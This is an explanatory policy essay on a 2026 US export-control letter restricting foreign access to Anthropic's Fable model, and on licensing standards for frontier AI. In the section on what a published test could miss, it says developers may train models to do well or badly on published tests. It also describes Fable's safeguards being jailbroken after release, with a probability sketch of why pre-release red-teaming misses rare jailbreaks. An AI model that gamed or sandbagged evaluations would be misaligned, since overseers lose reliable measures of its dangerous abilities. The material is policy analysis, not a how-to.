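| What the government might control | Who receives it when a customer uses Fable online | How well the law fits |
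|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nobody, because they stay on the servers | Well, but ordinary users are outside the control |
| Particular answers, such as working code for an attack | The customer who asked | Plausibly, if the answer is information needed for an item under the EAR |
| Any use of the model | Every customer | Badly, because BIS has not treated online use of software as an export |

The letter took the broadest approach. For foreigners inside the United States, it relied on the idea of a "deemed export", in which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question releases the model. The customer doesn't see the weights, source code or design. In 2016 BIS itself explained that theoretical or potential access to a technology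 is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

Commerce could reply that enough answers do reveal a model's abilities. In a process called distillation, a company sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse-engineering a program from its object code, the version a computer runs. Reverse-engineering is also possible but laborious, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports.

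The comparison is convincing for ordinary customers but less so for one that sends millions of systematic questions, because that customer may end up with a fairly good copy of the model it could not buy. But Anthropic can count each customer's questions, and limiting the number would address distillation far more directly than banning every foreigner, including those who ask very few.

BIS's long-standing view that remote use of software is not an export also weakens Commerce's position. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS's advisory opinions stating this view were still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, though a vote in one chamber is weak evidence of what an older statute means. BIS's own opinions are better evidence, and companies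 had relied on them for years. When BIS wrote its November rule on renting chips, it attached the licence requirement to the chips, not to the customer's access.

Controlling particular answers would avoid much of this difficulty, because the customer does receive the answer. The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and the control list already has entries for certain tools for breaking into computers, so a working attack program might need a licence. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone make. A developer could also comply with controls on answers by blocking the dangerous ones, and the dispute would then be about whether its filters worked.

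### From military intelligence to all foreigners

The main regulation that Commerce cited, § 744.22, is an end-use and end-user control on military-intelligence uses and users from a limited group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Without a letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence under § 744.22 only if it knew that such a user was involved. Commerce based the letter on paragraph (b), which covers an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to those users.

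Commerce can argue that this risk exists with any foreign customer. An intelligence officer in Beijing can open an account through a company in Singapore, and Anthropic would see only the company. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

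The same argument would also justify restricting American citizens, who can act as fronts as easily as Canadians, but the letter did not restrict them. If any conceivable diversion were enough, the list of countries in § 744.22 would have no effect, because goods can be diverted from anywhere. Nationality was at most a crude proxy for the danger. The restriction in the 2025 H20 letter also didn't match its stated reason, since the letter cited a supercomputer use but in practice set a technical limit. It did at least apply only to sales to the countries the rule covered.

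Lutnick also relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section fits a worldwide requirement better because it is not confined to military intelligence or to a few countries. It also mentions informing a single company that it needs a licence. But it covers technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and public comment, and there had been none on Fable.

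### Published software and the lawsuit

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published software, meaning software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion. That seems difficult, because anyone could buy access to Fable, but Anthropic had not released the program or its weights. The exclusion fits an open-weight model much better, since its developer puts the weights online for anyone to download.

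If two models are equally good at hacking, the one kept on its developer's guarded servers may need a licence, while the one with published weights does not. After publication, no seller is in a position to refuse a customer. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

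A customer, not Anthropic, sued the government. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers.

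Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, which left little for a court to vacate. Legion could still argue that the government might impose it again. No ruling in the case has been reported, so the questions about exports, releases and nationality remain open.

### The case for published standards

Critics of the letter mostly accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, but they want a test that developers can read beforehand. Anthropic also accepts that the government should have this power. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to be able to block models that outside assessments found too risky, with protection against political favouritism.

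Advance notice matters a great deal to a company that may spend a year and a large sum of money on a model. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether the government will review the result. Developers could not do this in June 2026, and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. De Mooy points out that the government can publish what triggers a review and still keep its testing methods secret. Export controls on encryption have long used published key lengths, while intelligence agencies kept secret which codes they could break.

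A published standard also makes unequal treatment easier to see. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk", and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that these circumstances led some people to suspect that the government was targeting the company. The suspicion may be unfair, since the Amazon report concerned only Anthropic's model. Commerce could have answered it by pointing to a threshold that Fable had crossed and GPT-5.5 had not, but no such threshold existed.

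Courts also need a standard to compare a decision with. A judge can decide whether a chip has a TPP of 4,800 much more easily than review a finding that a risk was "unacceptable", especially when the evidence is secret. The Export Control Reform Act makes challenges harder still, because it exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary statute under which courts review federal agencies. That exemption is one reason Legion argued that Commerce had no authority to act.

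### Bernstein and the licensing of speech

A licence requirement faces stricter constitutional limits if it restricts speech. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), a case about a civil rights march without a permit, the US Supreme Court held that officials who license speech need "narrow, objective, and definite standards". Without such standards, officials can refuse speakers they dislike and give an acceptable reason for it. Under other cases, officials must also decide quickly, and applicants must have prompt access to a court.

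Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, used this doctrine to challenge export controls in the 1990s. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle. As an essay in Lawfare recounts, he wanted to share it, but encryption was subject to export restrictions. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled in his favour. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the regulations gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate review by courts.

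The decision is well known, but it is a limited precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and Bernstein's case ended without a final ruling on the question.

Whether the same reasoning covers AI models depends partly on what the government restricts. The Lawfare essay argues that weights are not speech, because they work only as instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models have a claim to protection as "pure speech" because of what they are made from and what they model. The first view seems stronger for weights, since cryptographers read Snuffle but nobody reads a trillion numbers to learn their author's opinion. The June letter, however, cut people off from answers in ordinary language, which they do read. Foreigners abroad generally cannot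 claim First Amendment rights, but American customers can. They also lost access, though because of how Anthropic complied with the letter rather than because of its terms.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. These would add little burden for the government if its licensing standards were good, and would save it from having to rebuild the system after losing a court case.

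### What a published test could miss

The government's best reply is that a published standard based on pre-release tests could well have let Fable through. Anthropic had put safeguards on the model before releasing it, and outsiders then found a way around them.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a jailbreak works once in every 1,000 attempts, and testers make 1,000 independent attempts before release. The chance that they all fail is

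*0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37*

so the model has better than a one in three chance of passing. After release, attackers can make a million attempts, and they need to publish only one that works. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures, but that helps the attackers as well.

The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) describes frontier models as exposing the limits of current testing systems. Publishing a test can make it even less informative, because a developer may train its model to do well (or badly) on those questions. Writing a regulation with public comment also takes months, whereas BIS can send a letter in a day. Developers may have released several stronger models by the time the regulation is finished.

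These are good reasons for an emergency power, but not for leaving it without limits afterwards. De Mooy proposes a maximum period of review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal authority and gives its reasons. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that the control list does not yet cover. In January 2020, BIS used this category to control software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. The control took effect at once, and BIS asked for comments afterwards. But the control was public, described the software's features, and applied to every company that made such software. Controls under the category also expire after a year unless BIS renews them or moves the item to a permanent entry.

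### Which criteria could a developer apply?

A published standard for models would need a trigger, and the candidates differ in when the developer learns the answer.

| Criterion | When can the developer apply it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a published figure | Before training | It misses efficient models and skills added later |
| Score on a published test of dangerous skills | After training, before release | It covers only the skills in the test, and developers can train for it |
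| Score on a classified test | Only when the government reports the result | The developer cannot plan for it |
| Safeguards that withstand a set number of hours of attack | Before release | Someone may find a jailbreak in the next hour |
| Security of the weights against theft | Before release, with an audit | It does nothing about misuse by paying customers |
| Nationality or purpose of the users | Often not even after release | Users can lie, and business customers stand between them and the developer |

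Test scores are the most direct measure of the danger, but they are objective only if the standard fixes the test conditions. A model that solves a hacking task in 10 per cent of attempts has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten. Two honest laboratories could report very different scores for the same model if one allowed a single attempt and the other ten. The control on lathes deals with this by naming an edition of an ISO standard, which prescribes how many times the engineer moves the axis. A standard for models would have to specify the number of attempts, the time allowed, the tools, and whether the safeguards are switched on. Fable and Mythos might get much the same score with safeguards off.

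Security measures are easier to audit, since an inspector can check who has access to the weights and whether the servers limit how much data can leave. They matter most for preventing a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights. But even perfect security for Fable's weights would not have prevented the June 2026 jailbreak.

De Mooy would combine the criteria. A public compute or capability threshold would determine which models need a review, and tests of dangerous skills would decide the outcome. This resembles licensing for listed chips, where a number determines whether officials review a sale and the officials then decide whether to allow it. Developers could check for themselves whether they faced a review, but they would have to wait for the result, so the length of the wait would matter as much as the choice of threshold.

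### Access before release in December 2026

The current arrangement is voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency designs the process, and a classified benchmark measures the model's hacking skills. The order states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

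The letter to Anthropic came ten days later, and developers have since had reason to doubt that "voluntary" is accurate. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It got approval for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, calls the result de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, which leans right, had reached the same conclusion in June.

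The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not publish the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials discussed the framework with executives from leading AI companies the next day. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that it covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking skills and exempts American open-weight models (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). They expected it to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

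"State of the art" is a poor trigger for a developer to apply, even if it knows its own model's score exactly. Whether a score of 70 counts depends on what rivals have achieved, perhaps with unreleased models. A model could be covered in March and an identical one exempt in June because a competitor had moved ahead, although both would be equally useful to a hacker. Ramkumar's sources expected the companies and the White House to interpret the phrase differently.

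The exemption for open models is easy to apply. It follows the EAR's exclusion for published software, and it spares small developers a review they could not afford. But it is hard to defend as a security measure, because a month before release is the last time anyone can usefully review an open model. After release, nobody can withdraw it the way Anthropic withdrew Fable.

Companies also have unequal access to the rules. The administration previewed the framework to the large developers but not to most open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition from both left and right has asked for the framework's publication. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November. The administration had also asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute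 early access to their models, but it dropped the request by October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Several bills in Congress would replace parts of this arrangement with statute. One of them, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits and security testing. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same figure BIS used in 4E091.
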